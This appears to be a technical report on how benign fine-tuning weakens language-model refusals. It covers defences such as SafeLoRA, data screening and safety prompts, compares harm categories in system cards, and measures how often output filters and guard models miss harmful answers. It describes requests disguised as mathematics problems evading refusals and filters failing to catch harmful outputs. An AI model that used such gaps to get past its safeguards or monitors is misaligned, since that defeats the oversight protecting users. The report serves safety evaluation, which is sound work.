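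| Training | DirectHarm4: harmful | GSM-Danger: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 11.0% | 22% |
| Mathematics and safety examples | 0.3% | 14% |

The safety examples were also blunt requests, and they more than reversed the rise in harmful outputs on DirectHarm4 but reversed less than half of it on GSM-Danger. A company that trains a model on mathematics problems will mostly receive prompts that look like them, so the weaker protection on GSM-Danger matters more for its model than for a general chatbot.

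### Restricting the change in weights

*Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced a way to adjust a model after fine-tuning, without any safety examples or further training. It works on each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's. The difference, V, shows how the developer's chat and safety training changed the matrix.
2. Calculate P = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying another change by P favours the directions in which V is large and shrinks or removes the rest.
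3. Fine-tune the chat model with LoRA as usual, which produces an update ΔW.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and PΔW. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common.
5. If the similarity is no higher than a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise, keep ΔW.

Suppose V is 1 unit long and points north, and fine-tuning moves the weights 1 unit north and 3 units east. Multiplying this update by P removes the eastward part. The similarity between the original and projected updates is 1/√10, or about 0.32, so with a threshold of 0.5 the method keeps only the northward part. If the update were 1 unit north and 1 unit east, the similarity would be about 0.71 and the method would keep the whole update.

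V contains everything the pretrained model learned while becoming a chat model, including how to follow instructions, yet the method assumes that V represents safety. The discarded part of an update may also contain what the model needed for its new task. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes a version that weakens the parts outside the safety directions instead of discarding them.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied SafeLoRA to the four models they had trained on tasks with checkable answers. The table compares the most accurate version from ordinary LoRA with the most accurate from SafeLoRA, in percentages.

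| Training data | Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 35.8 → 32.7 | 68.5 → 67.8 | 72.8 → 79.1 | 76.8 → 81.6 |
| | Harmful | 11.2 → 7.2 | 6.9 → 3.2 | 8.5 → 6.9 | 7.0 → 5.9 |
| Science10k | Accuracy | 55.4 → 47.4 | 74.1 → 69.9 | 75.3 → 76.8 | 77.7 → 75.9 |
| | Harmful | 10.8 → 8.3 | 3.6 → 6.7 | 14.2 → 8.3 | 5.7 → 9.7 |

SafeLoRA worked well on school mathematics, where it lowered all four harmful-output rates and made both Qwen models more accurate. On the science questions in ARC, it lowered the smallest Llama's accuracy by 8 points, and it made both 8B models less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA did. Across ARC and BoolQ, the harmful-output rate fell by at least a point in ten of sixteen cases, rose by at least a point in four and changed by less than a point in two, while accuracy fell in eleven. The largest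 fall in the harmful-output rate, from 48.7% to 5.8% for Qwen3-4B on ARC, is hard to interpret because Llama Guard had wrongly flagged many single-letter replies from the ordinary LoRA version.

A developer could instead choose the safest SafeLoRA version, but that can remove most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the safest version had a harmful-output rate of 2.5% and an accuracy of 49.7%, barely above the original model's 45.9%. The 2.5% is probably slightly too low, because the researchers chose the version using the same prompts they used to measure its rate.

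The threshold also needs tuning for each model. *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes trying values from 0.1 to 1.0. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 0.5 after their three tasks, Llama's harmful-output rate fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, but its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Mistral's harmful-output rate didn't improve. In one task order, raising the threshold to 1.0 cut Mistral's rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's 52.1%. But a threshold of 1.0 replaces every update, and the researchers didn't measure task scores for SafeLoRA, so Mistral may have lost much of what it had just learned.

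### Screening the training data

Since some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, a developer can try to remove the worst ones before training. An ordinary content filter is poorly suited to this, because the examples contain nothing harmful. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each example by how far it would push the model towards complying.

They first take 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of answer gives a compliance direction, v. They measure it in the layer that best separates compliance from refusal. Each training example then gets the score

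score = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v

Here h is the average internal activity over an answer, and the dot means only the difference along v counts. A high score means the training answer is more compliant than what the model would have written itself. Generating an answer to every prompt would be slow, so the researchers use the activity at the end of the prompt in place of the activity over the model's own answer.

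The ranking clearly helps predict how often a model will produce harmful outputs after fine-tuning. Llama-3-8B had a harmful-output rate of 91% on DirectHarm4 after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring Dolly examples and 2% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones. When Llama Guard 3 ranked the examples instead, even training on the 1,000 it ranked as least risky produced a rate of 67%.

Filtering a larger data set was less effective. The researchers took 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the riskiest 20% and trained on the rest. The table gives the harmful-output rates on DirectHarm4.

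| Model | Training data | Before training | All examples | Riskiest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

Screening almost fully protected Llama-3-8B on Alpaca, but on Dolly the same model still answered 60% of the harmful requests, nearly five times its original rate. The remaining 8,000 examples evidently included many that weakened refusals. A developer could remove more, but Zhang and colleagues found that the risky examples tend to be open-ended questions with long answers, so anyone training a model to answer such questions would be discarding the data they most need.

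### Changing the prompt

Many chat products use a safety prompt, a standing instruction to be helpful but avoid harm. Lyu and colleagues found that it is safer to leave this prompt out during fine-tuning and add it only at deployment, even though including it would make training match actual use. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for six epochs with three seeds, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data once. The harmful-output rates below are for DirectHarm4.

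| Safety prompt | Llama-2: harmful | Llama-2: accuracy | GPT-3.5: harmful | GPT-3.5: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.0% | 33.4% | 22.8% | 72.7% |
| In training and use | 18.1% | 33.5% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Only in use | 1.1% | 30.0% | 4.5% | 72.4% |

Training with the safety prompt led to a higher rate of harmful outputs than never using one. Perhaps the model learned to treat the prompt as the usual opening to a mathematics problem, which would weaken its connection with refusing, but Lyu and colleagues say they do not know why adding the prompt only after training works. Switching to a different safety prompt after training with one did not fully solve the problem, and stopping training early was less effective than their method. With the prompt added only after training, Llama-2's rate on GSM-Danger was 5%, compared with 14% when it was trained on safety examples and no safety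 prompt was used.

The method takes almost no effort to try, and in these tests it lowered Llama-2's accuracy by about 3 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by less than 1. Both models are from 2023, and newer ones may respond differently. The protection also depends on the prompt, so it does little for a model whose weights anyone can download and run without that prompt.

### Starting from a safer model

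Another option is to choose a model whose safety is harder to undo. SafeLM-1.7B's developers built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with SmolLM2-1.7B, a counterpart with ordinary pretraining. Both models had received the same safety training after pretraining. One epoch of fine-tuning on GSM8K raised the average harmful-output rate on four test sets from 0.2% to 0.8% for SafeLM and from 2.6% to 14.2% for SmolLM2.

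However, SafeLM is much less capable than SmolLM2. It scored 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6%. SafeLM may give fewer harmful answers partly because it is less able to answer questions of any kind.

Shang and colleagues therefore tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to more capable models. The student model wrote its own continuations, and SafeLM supplied its probabilities for each next token. A SmolLM2 student trained this way had a rate of only 5.2% after fine-tuning on GSM8K and kept its general ability, so SafeLM's weakness cannot explain the whole benefit. When the student instead learned from text that SafeLM had written, the rate was 15.5%, no better than after ordinary safety training. The gain from the first method was smaller for Llama-3-8B, whose rate after GSM8K was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training. With SmolLM2,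 it disappeared when at least 20% of the later training data was harmful.

A customer with a fixed budget probably can't use this method, because it requires a safety-pretrained teacher and a substantial round of training before training on the customer's own task begins. It makes more sense for a company that releases models for others to fine-tune.

### Checking the result

Whichever method a developer chooses, they should first test the original model on both harmful and harmless prompts. Mistral began with a harmful-output rate of 52.1%, so keeping its original behaviour would have been a poor goal. Running the same prompts again after training shows what changed. The developer should use separate prompts to choose a threshold or a mix of examples, because a setting chosen on the test prompts may score well on them by chance.

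A model that goes through several rounds of training needs to be tested after each one. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's runs without safety examples, Llama's rate of harmful outputs rose from 5.8% to only 10.4% when science questions were the first task, but averaged 47.7% at the end of runs where they were the last. Testing each task separately would not have shown this difference.

Some of the test prompts should look like the training data. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, Lyu and colleagues' Llama-2 model answered 0.3% of the direct requests in AdvBench but 22% of the harmful requests written as mathematics problems. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite similar evidence that models may answer a harmful request when it is written as a multiple-choice question. Reading a sample of the answers also helps to catch meaningless ones.

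Finally, the developer should repeat the training with several seeds before trusting a small improvement. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's repeated runs, the harmful-output rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. Variation of that size makes many of SafeLoRA's gains and losses of 1 to 4 points uncertain, but it is too small to cast doubt on replay's effect on Mistral.

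## Do violent, sexual and other harms change together?

Different kinds of harm don't always change together. After one round of reasoning training, a model gave twice as many harmful answers about physical dangers, but its hateful answers did not increase. These differences are hard to confirm because most studies use few prompts of each kind. The evidence on sexual content is especially limited.

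An overall rate can hide these differences because it mostly reflects the most common kind of prompt in the test. In a test with 900 prompts about fraud and 100 about violence, a rise from 5% to 25% in the share of violence prompts that produce violent outputs would add only 2 percentage points to the overall rate.

### Hate and physical danger after reasoning training

Cho and colleagues used separate prompt sets, so kinds of harm can be compared in models that all began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the harmful-output rates without filters on their four smaller sets, with the number of prompts in brackets.

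| Training | Hate (178) | Physical safety (100) | Polarising topics (40) | Harmful questions (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 16% | 5% | 10% |
| SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 5.6% | 35% | 5% | 33% |
| SFT (s1.1-32B) | 20.2% | 29% | 30% | 45% |
| RLVR, mathematics | 6.7% | 14% | 2.5% | 12% |

In OpenThinker, physical-safety failures rose by 19 points, while hateful answers fell from 12 to 10. The two changes differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of about 13, so the gap probably isn't due to chance. But in s1.1, both rates rose by about 13 points. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always weaken one kind of refusal more than the other, and whether it does may depend on the training data.

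The result for OpenThinker also depends on the judge. On Cho and colleagues' 0-to-4 harmfulness scale, the model's average score did rise on the hate prompts, from 0.54 to 0.90, and it rose from 1.36 to 1.87 on the physical safety prompts. The difference between the two increases is well within the margin of error. OpenThinker may have started writing mildly hateful text that HarmBench's stricter classifier did not count as harmful.

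Physical safety also did worse than hate in five of the six RLVR runs, but some of the gaps were only about a point, and even the largest could be due to chance. The physical-safety prompts cover bodily danger in general, so they are only a rough guide to violence. None of the sets isolates sexual content or self-harm.

### Kinds of harm after ordinary fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues tested more kinds of harm, with 30 prompts for each of 11 categories. After benign fine-tuning, safety weakened most consistently for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 and with every benign data set. Physical harm, adult content and the category that combines hate, harassment and violence were not among the weakest categories.

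Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have included fewer examples of the weaker categories, or that the pretraining text covered the subjects unevenly. Company rules might also explain part of Llama-2's result. Meta's rules at the time had no counterpart to OpenAI's bans on political campaigning and economic harm, so Meta may have trained its model less on those subjects. But GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same weakness, even though OpenAI banned both.

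The repeated pattern is good evidence that random noise in training didn't cause it. It is weaker evidence of a difference between the categories themselves, because every model answered the same 30 prompts in each one. If the malware prompts happened to be milder or more technical than the hate prompts, models would start complying with them first in every run. With only 30 prompts per category, a rate of 16% also has a margin of error of about 13 points.

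The task can matter as much as the subject. Jan and colleagues asked for harmful code, mostly malware, and separately for harmful writing, which included hate speech and the promotion of drugs. Fine-tuning on ordinary code raised GPT-4o-mini's rate on the code requests from 12% to 48%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 39% to 90%. On the writing requests, GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0% and Llama rose only to 4%. Even before fine-tuning, however, GPT-4o-mini answered 92% of the translation requests, many of which involved hateful statements. Its refusals therefore depended on what the user wanted done with the hateful material, so these results don't establish that fine-tuning weakened refusals of malware but not of hate.

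Yong and Bach provide some evidence of a weakness across subjects. Their reasoning models produced justifications for answering harmful requests across StrongREJECT's categories, which include hate and discrimination, nonviolent crime and illegal goods. This shows that the behavior is widespread, but not that training raised the rate of harmful outputs equally in every category.

### What developers report about their own models

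Developers publish safety results for a new model in a report called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models released that August, give separate scores for eight kinds of harm. OpenAI tested the models without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT. The table converts OpenAI's scores into percentages of unsafe answers. An asterisk marks a change that OpenAI found statistically significant.

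| Kind of harm | GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June version → GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 7.5 → 6.6 | 3.3 → 4.1 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 7.3 → 4.3 | 1.3 → 0.3 |
| Extremism | 0.0 → 5.7 | 5.7 → 9.4 |
| Hate | 9.6 → 17.3 | 3.5 → 1.8 |
| Self-harm | 11.6 → 12.2 | 6.3 → 6.6 |
| Gore | 13.3 → 29.7* | 17.3 → 23.5* |
| Sexual content | 14.3 → 19.4* | 3.0 → 8.6* |
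| Sexual content involving minors | 15.5 → 19.0 | 6.1 → 7.8 |

These rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests from difficult conversations that its earlier models had handled badly.

Results for gore and sexual content got clearly worse both times, while results for violent wrongdoing barely changed. OpenAI defines gore as graphic or gratuitously gory content, and its violent wrongdoing category covers violent roleplay and help with violence. A single "violence" score would have combined graphic descriptions with help in causing injury.

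A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In the earlier comparison, the rate of unsafe answers about hate rose by 7.7 points, which was not significant, but a smaller rise for sexual content was. The hate test probably has fewer prompts, since its two rates in the later comparison match two failures and one failure out of 57 prompts.

Only figures from the same report are comparable. GPT-5.5 Instant's rate for hate is 17.3% in the May report and 0% in the August report. OpenAI warns that its prompts, graders and policies change between reports, and that it sometimes retests later versions of a model.

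OpenAI's updates to the same product also changed some categories much more than others. In the August tests, the original GPT-5.5 Instant gave unsafe answers to 16.4% of the sexual prompts, while an update released in May did so for 1.1%. For self-harm prompts, the rate fell only from 15.6% to 12.5%.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because successive products can differ in many ways. The rises in gore and sexual content aren't inevitable. GPT-5.6 Luna, released alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, had a lower rate for gore than the model it replaced. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in every category, again without outside safeguards.

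### Self-harm in longer conversations

A test of single answers can miss changes in how a model handles self-harm, because the danger may become clear only over a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor when OpenAI graded one answer per conversation. But in simulated conversations with a difficult user, 9.9% of its messages broke the rules on self-harm, compared with 3.3% for its predecessor, a significant increase. OpenAI saw no increase when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

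Anthropic also found a change specific to this subject in its 2026 models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models generally performed about as well as earlier ones on its safety tests, but some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and some areas of child safety had room for improvement. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt on its own chat site, claude.ai. Businesses that use the models with their own system prompts would not automatically get that fix.

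Self-harm may change separately from other harms because a good answer requires the model to detect signs of distress and respond supportively, not only refuse. OpenAI tests this with conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intentions, and reports significant gains for GPT-6 Astra on both self-harm and violence.

### Why sexual content is hard to compare

Companies' rules on sexual content differ, so the same rate of sexual outputs can mean different things for different products. When Qi and colleagues wrote their test in 2023, OpenAI banned adult content and dating apps, while the closest rule for Llama-2 covered sexual solicitation.

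Suppose a test has 100 sexual prompts, of which 40 ask for fiction about consenting adults and 60 ask for material that every company bans. A model built for a product that permits adult fiction writes all 40 stories and wrongly answers 3 of the other 60 prompts. Its harmful-output rate is 3% under its own product's rules and 43% under the rules of a company that bans erotica. A model that refuses the stories but makes the same 3 mistakes scores 3% under both. The two models differ by 40 points under the stricter rules only because the first was built for a product that permits adult fiction.

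The same problem affects comparisons over time. If a company allows more adult fiction and trains its model to write it, the rate of harmful outputs will rise on the old test but may not change on an updated one. A rise in sexual outputs after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret unless the rules stayed the same and the tester can separate permitted fiction from banned material.

The rules can differ between users of one product. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), ChatGPT applies stricter limits to sexual, romantic and violent roleplay for users classified as under 18 or whose age is uncertain. Adults can verify their age to get adult features. A tester therefore has to state which kind of account the test represents.

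Stricter rules don't necessarily produce a higher failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsuitable answers to 2.9% of the prompts in OpenAI's test of sexual content for teenagers, compared with 8.6% in the general test. The prompts differ, and OpenAI trains the model to be more cautious with teenagers. OpenAI also uses a safeguard outside the model to block graphic erotic content for all users, so the 8.6% doesn't show how much such content adults received.

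Developers have good reason to test sexual content involving minors separately. They ban it whether or not a product allows adult fiction, so the rule is much easier to apply consistently. Even a few failures are serious, and a combined rate could hide them. If 50 prompts in a set of 500 involved minors and failures on those rose from none to 5, the combined rate would rise by only one percentage point. OpenAI's rate for this category rose in both comparisons, but neither rise was statistically significant, so both could be due to chance.

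These results don't show how fine-tuning for accuracy affects sexual content. Cho and colleagues had no set of sexual prompts, Qi and colleagues had 30, and OpenAI compared finished products. Fine-tuning could plausibly affect sexual content either less or more than other harms.

### What would show that one category changes more?

To show that fine-tuning affects violence more than hate, for example, researchers need to compare the changes directly:

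difference = (violence rate after − before) − (hate rate after − before)

To show that two categories changed by different amounts, a study has to test the difference between the changes directly, and it needs many prompts to do so. If only one change is statistically significant, the other may simply have been measured with a smaller test. If each category has n prompts and the result changes for 15% of them after training, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 / n). That is about 20 percentage points with 30 prompts per category, as in Qi and colleagues' test, 11 points with 100 prompts, and 3 points with 1,000, the number per category in each of AILuminate's sets.

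Testing many categories also produces false alarms. If nothing had changed in eight independent categories, tests at the usual 5% significance level would flag at least one of them about a third of the time. OpenAI's results for gore and sexual content are more convincing than a single flagged category because both got significantly worse in two separate comparisons.

The prompts in each category should also be equally difficult. In s1.1, failure rates on hate and physical safety rose by almost the same number of percentage points, but the hate rate tripled while the physical-safety rate less than doubled. Which category weakened more depends on whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing prompts with similar starting failure rates in each category and the same mix of questions, instructions and code. They should use one set of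 the model's answers to choose the prompts and another to measure the starting rates, because a model that failed a prompt once by chance will tend to do better on it the next time.

Researchers need to check the judge against human labels within each category. Suppose violent and hateful outputs both rise from 10% to 30%, but the judge misses a tenth of the violent ones and half of the hateful ones. Even with no false alarms, it would report a rise of 18 percentage points for violence and 10 for hate. Qi and colleagues found this kind of bias in common moderation tools, which concentrate on toxic and explicit language and often miss malware, deception and physical harm. A study that relied on these tools could find a change in sexual content and overlook an equally large one in dangerous instructions.

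## How many harmful outputs do filters catch?

In published tests, output filters have caught between about a third and more than nine-tenths of harmful answers, depending on the filter, its settings and the kind of answer. Because harmful answers are rare in ordinary use, most of what a filter blocks can be harmless even when its false-alarm rate is low. There is little evidence on fine-tuned models, and the main study of them tested filters that check requests rather than answers.

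### How an output filter works

An output filter is a classifier that reads the model's answer, alone or together with the user's request, and scores how likely the answer is to break the rules. The system blocks answers whose scores reach a set threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

Filters work better when they also read the request, because the request can change what an answer means. "Yes, that would work" is harmless after a question about a recipe but may be harmful after a question about hiding a theft.

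A filter can check the finished answer or check the text as the model writes it. Checking the finished answer lets the filter judge the whole text, but the user must either wait or see text that the system may later remove. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a filter that scores every token and can stop an answer midway. One version stops the answer when any token scores at least 0.91 or three in a row score at least 0.86. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* that if the model can also take actions, such as sending an email, a check on its answer may come too late.

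### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase. It is fast and easy to understand, but, like a toxicity score, it can miss harmful text that is politely worded. It also blocks harmless text, which often contains a listed word. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program.

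Trained filters can also learn to flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words. When Karne fine-tuned a filter on harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, its false-alarm rate on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 0.4% to 13.7%, because none of the harmless training examples contained alarming words.

Later trained guard models followed the pattern of Meta's Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to label requests and answers according to a list of risks. Zaratiana and colleagues compared their own filter with six others using F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a filter flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. Average scores on four sets of answers ranged from 66.5 for Google's ShieldGemma to 84.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and Llama Guard 4 scored 70.8. ShieldGemma was the largest of the seven, so a larger filter is not necessarily better.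 The researchers' own filter scored 82.7 with about a fortieth as many parameters as Llama Guard 4. It took 26 to 73 milliseconds per text, while Qwen3Guard took more than 420.

Answers are usually harder to classify than requests. Llama Guard 4 scored 97.2 on HarmBench's requests but 83.3 on its answers, and *HaloGuard 2.0* reports the same pattern on three test sets that label both. This may be because the aim of a harmful request tends to be explicit, while an answer can mix warnings, general facts and real help.

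Some guard models take a written policy as input along with the text they check, so a company can change its rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the filter. But these models need more computing time because they have to process the policy and write out a verdict, sometimes after long reasoning.

These models are also harder to adjust. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, found that reasoning models' scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to avoid false alarms also loses many correct detections. Their own filter, Iris, was trained to give a separate score for each of its 14 built-in categories of harm. At the usual settings, a DeepSeek model given the same policy almost matched Iris on requests, with an F1 of 88.5 against 88.8. When false alarms were limited to 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones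 and DeepSeek only 46.6%.

Iris caught 93.2% of harmful answers at the same limit, and the next best filter caught 65.7%. Ovalle and colleagues wrote the policy and built both the test and the filter, so the gap may be smaller under a different policy. They designed Iris to flag logged conversations for human review, where a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but does not interrupt a user.

A filter can instead read the main model's internal activity, as Cao and colleagues' linear probes did. The main model computes this activity anyway, so the filter can be small and fast. But running it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have. A filter trained on one model also may not work on another.

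### Why most blocked answers can be harmless

Suppose a chat service handles 10,000 exchanges. Ten of the requests are harmful, and the model refuses nine and answers one. An output filter with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would on average produce these results:

| | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| **1 harmful answer** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **9,999 harmless answers** | 100 | 9,899 |

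Fewer than one in a hundred of the answers the filter blocks are harmful, even though it works as its makers promise. False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare, as they do with a judge. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of the blocked answers to be harmful.

Filters often do worse than this on test sets. *TRACE* (2026), a safety test for reasoning models, compares 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. A filter with that false-alarm rate would block about 910 of the harmless answers in the example. But test sets often include harmless items that look dangerous, so false alarms should be rarer in ordinary use.

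Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire ran 150,454 real user inputs through a system with an output filter. The filter blocked about 172 of the exchanges (0.114%), and in about 140 of these the user's request was harmless. The false-alarm rate was therefore roughly a tenth of the 1% in the example, but about four-fifths of the blocks still affected people whose requests were harmless. Some of the blocked answers to harmless requests may have been harmful anyway, since a model can respond badly to an innocent question.

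An automatic judge labeled about 120 of the answers that got past the filter as harmful. If those labels are right, the filter missed 41% of the harmful answers even if all 172 answers it blocked were harmful. But many of the 120 could be false alarms by the judge, which was used because privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations.

### Checking requests or answers

A developer can use the same filter on prompts, responses or both. Hu and colleagues compared these choices on 1,250 conversations about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. People wrote the prompts, GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 generated the responses, and people labelled both the prompts and the responses. Microsoft's commercial filter rated the severity of each text and blocked anything rated medium or high.

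| What the filter checks | Harmful answers shown | Conversations blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Requests | 16 | 622 | 41 |
| Answers | 30 | 120 | 26 |
| Both | 12 | 651 | 65 |

The output filter caught 16 of the 46 harmful answers, a miss rate of 65%. The input filter stopped 30 of them, but it blocked half of all conversations. In a test on a public set of 5,654 prompts, scored by an automatic judge, a different output filter missed 35 of 75 harmful answers. Hu and colleagues note that both filters suit short, prompt-like text, which may explain why they did poorly on answers.

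Hu and colleagues also measured how often users got a safe and relevant response. The rate was 86% with the output filter and 48% with the input filter. This gap exaggerates the harm to ordinary users, because a refusal counted as relevant if it addressed the request. Most of the requests that the input filter blocked were harmful, so it often replaced a thoughtful refusal from the model with a standard one. Among conversations with harmless requests, the input filter blocked 41 and the output filter blocked 26.

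A system can also rewrite a blocked answer and check it again. In the same test, a small model turned 117 of the 120 blocked answers into responses that reviewers judged safe and relevant. Rewriting did not change the 30 harmful answers that the filter missed. Some rewritten answers on subjects close to self-harm also lost details of where to get help.

In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) argue more directly for judging answers. They built OutGuard, a filter for models that take images as well as text. Before the user sees an answer, OutGuard predicts from the model's internal activity whether the answer will be harmful. During training, they counted refusals and warnings as safe even when the request was harmful.

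Li and Zhan compared OutGuard with an earlier filter called LoD, which also reads internal activity but classifies the request. They then retrained LoD on OutGuard's training data, with labels based on the answers. The main test combined ordinary questions about images with harmful requests. The last column covers only XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Model | Filter | Judges | Missed | False alarms | False alarms on XSTest |
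|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | LoD | Requests | 0.3% | 62.5% | 88.4% |
| | LoD, retrained | Answers | 9.5% | 11.2% | 70.8% |
| | OutGuard | Answers | 5.5% | 7.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | LoD | Requests | 0.0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| | LoD, retrained | Answers | 0.3% | 13.0% | 100% |
| | OutGuard | Answers | 1.2% | 6.3% | 63.2% |

Retraining removed about four-fifths of LoD's false alarms on the main test. Comparing the two versions of LoD is more informative than comparing LoD with OutGuard, because both versions have the same design, though retraining changed the training examples as well as the labels.

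The scoring also favours filters that judge answers. If a filter blocks a harmful request that the model would have refused, Li and Zhan count a false alarm, although the user loses little. The XSTest prompts they used avoid this problem because they are all harmless. On those prompts, retraining helped much less on LLaVA and not at all on Qwen, and OutGuard still blocked around 60% of them. Judging answers does seem to reduce false alarms, but many of the false alarms it removed on the main test were probably blocks on harmful requests.

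### What each of Jev's checks stopped

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested both kinds of check in one system. Jev is a commercial model that answers a developer's question, such as whether a text is harmful, with a probability. They used it to guard Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that refuses few requests, and tested the system on 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts from XSTest.

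In the first setup, Jev checked only the requests and blocked any with a harm score of at least 0.5. In the second, it blocked requests that scored at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For the requests in between, the model wrote an answer, which Jev blocked if it scored at least 0.5.

| Setup | AdvBench: answered | XSTest unsafe: answered | XSTest safe: refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
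| No filter | 349 of 520 | 178 of 200 | 3 of 250 |
| Request check | 2 of 520 | 15 of 200 | 27 of 250 |
| Request check and answer review | 3 of 520 | 37 of 200 | 10 of 250 |

The request check blocked 517 of the AdvBench prompts. The model would have refused 170 of those anyway, so the check prevented 347 answers. It also blocked 181 of XSTest's unsafe prompts and 24 of its safe ones. AdvBench makes the check look better than it is because its requests are blunt. They received an average harm score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for XSTest's unsafe prompts.

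The answer review blocked far less than the request check. In the second setup, the request check blocked 662 prompts, and only 79 answers went to review. The review blocked 7 of the 36 answers to harmful prompts and 6 of the 43 answers to harmless ones. One of the researchers read all 13 blocked answers and judged 7 harmful and 6 safe, so nearly half of the blocks were mistakes.

The review's miss rate is unknown, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari did not report how many of the answers it let through were harmful. In their tables, "answered" only means that the answer contained none of 14 refusal phrases and that Jev did not block it. This method once misclassified a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. They read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found 34 harmful. If the same proportion of the 36 answers sent to review were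 harmful, the review missed about three-quarters of the harmful ones. But those 36 answers may have been milder, because they came from requests that were hard for Jev to classify. Jev also reviewed each answer without seeing the request, which may have hidden the answer's purpose.

The second setup, with answer review, refused or blocked 10 harmless prompts instead of 27, but most of that gain came from looser thresholds. Raising the threshold of the simple request check to 0.765 also reduced the number to 10. At that setting, the model answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts, compared with 5.6% for the setup with answer review. After the researchers tuned all the thresholds, the setup with answer review did slightly better, at 3.9%.

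That small advantage may not carry over to other prompts. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, both approaches let through 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused or blocked 14.0% of harmless ones. With the best thresholds, the two-stage setup reviewed no answers. The 14.0% exceeded the 10% limit they had set when choosing the thresholds.

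### When fine-tuning raises the model's rate

Fine-tuning can easily triple a model's rate of harmful outputs. In the example of 10,000 exchanges, the model would then answer three of the ten harmful requests instead of one. With the same 10% miss rate, the filter would stop 2.7 of those answers and let 0.3 through, three times as many as before. It would still block about 100 harmless answers, so the operator might see only two extra blocks and not notice that the model had changed.

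But the miss rate may not stay at 10%. If the filter missed 2% of the two extra answers, the number getting through would rise from 0.1 to 0.14. If it missed 40%, the number would rise to 0.9, nine times the original number.

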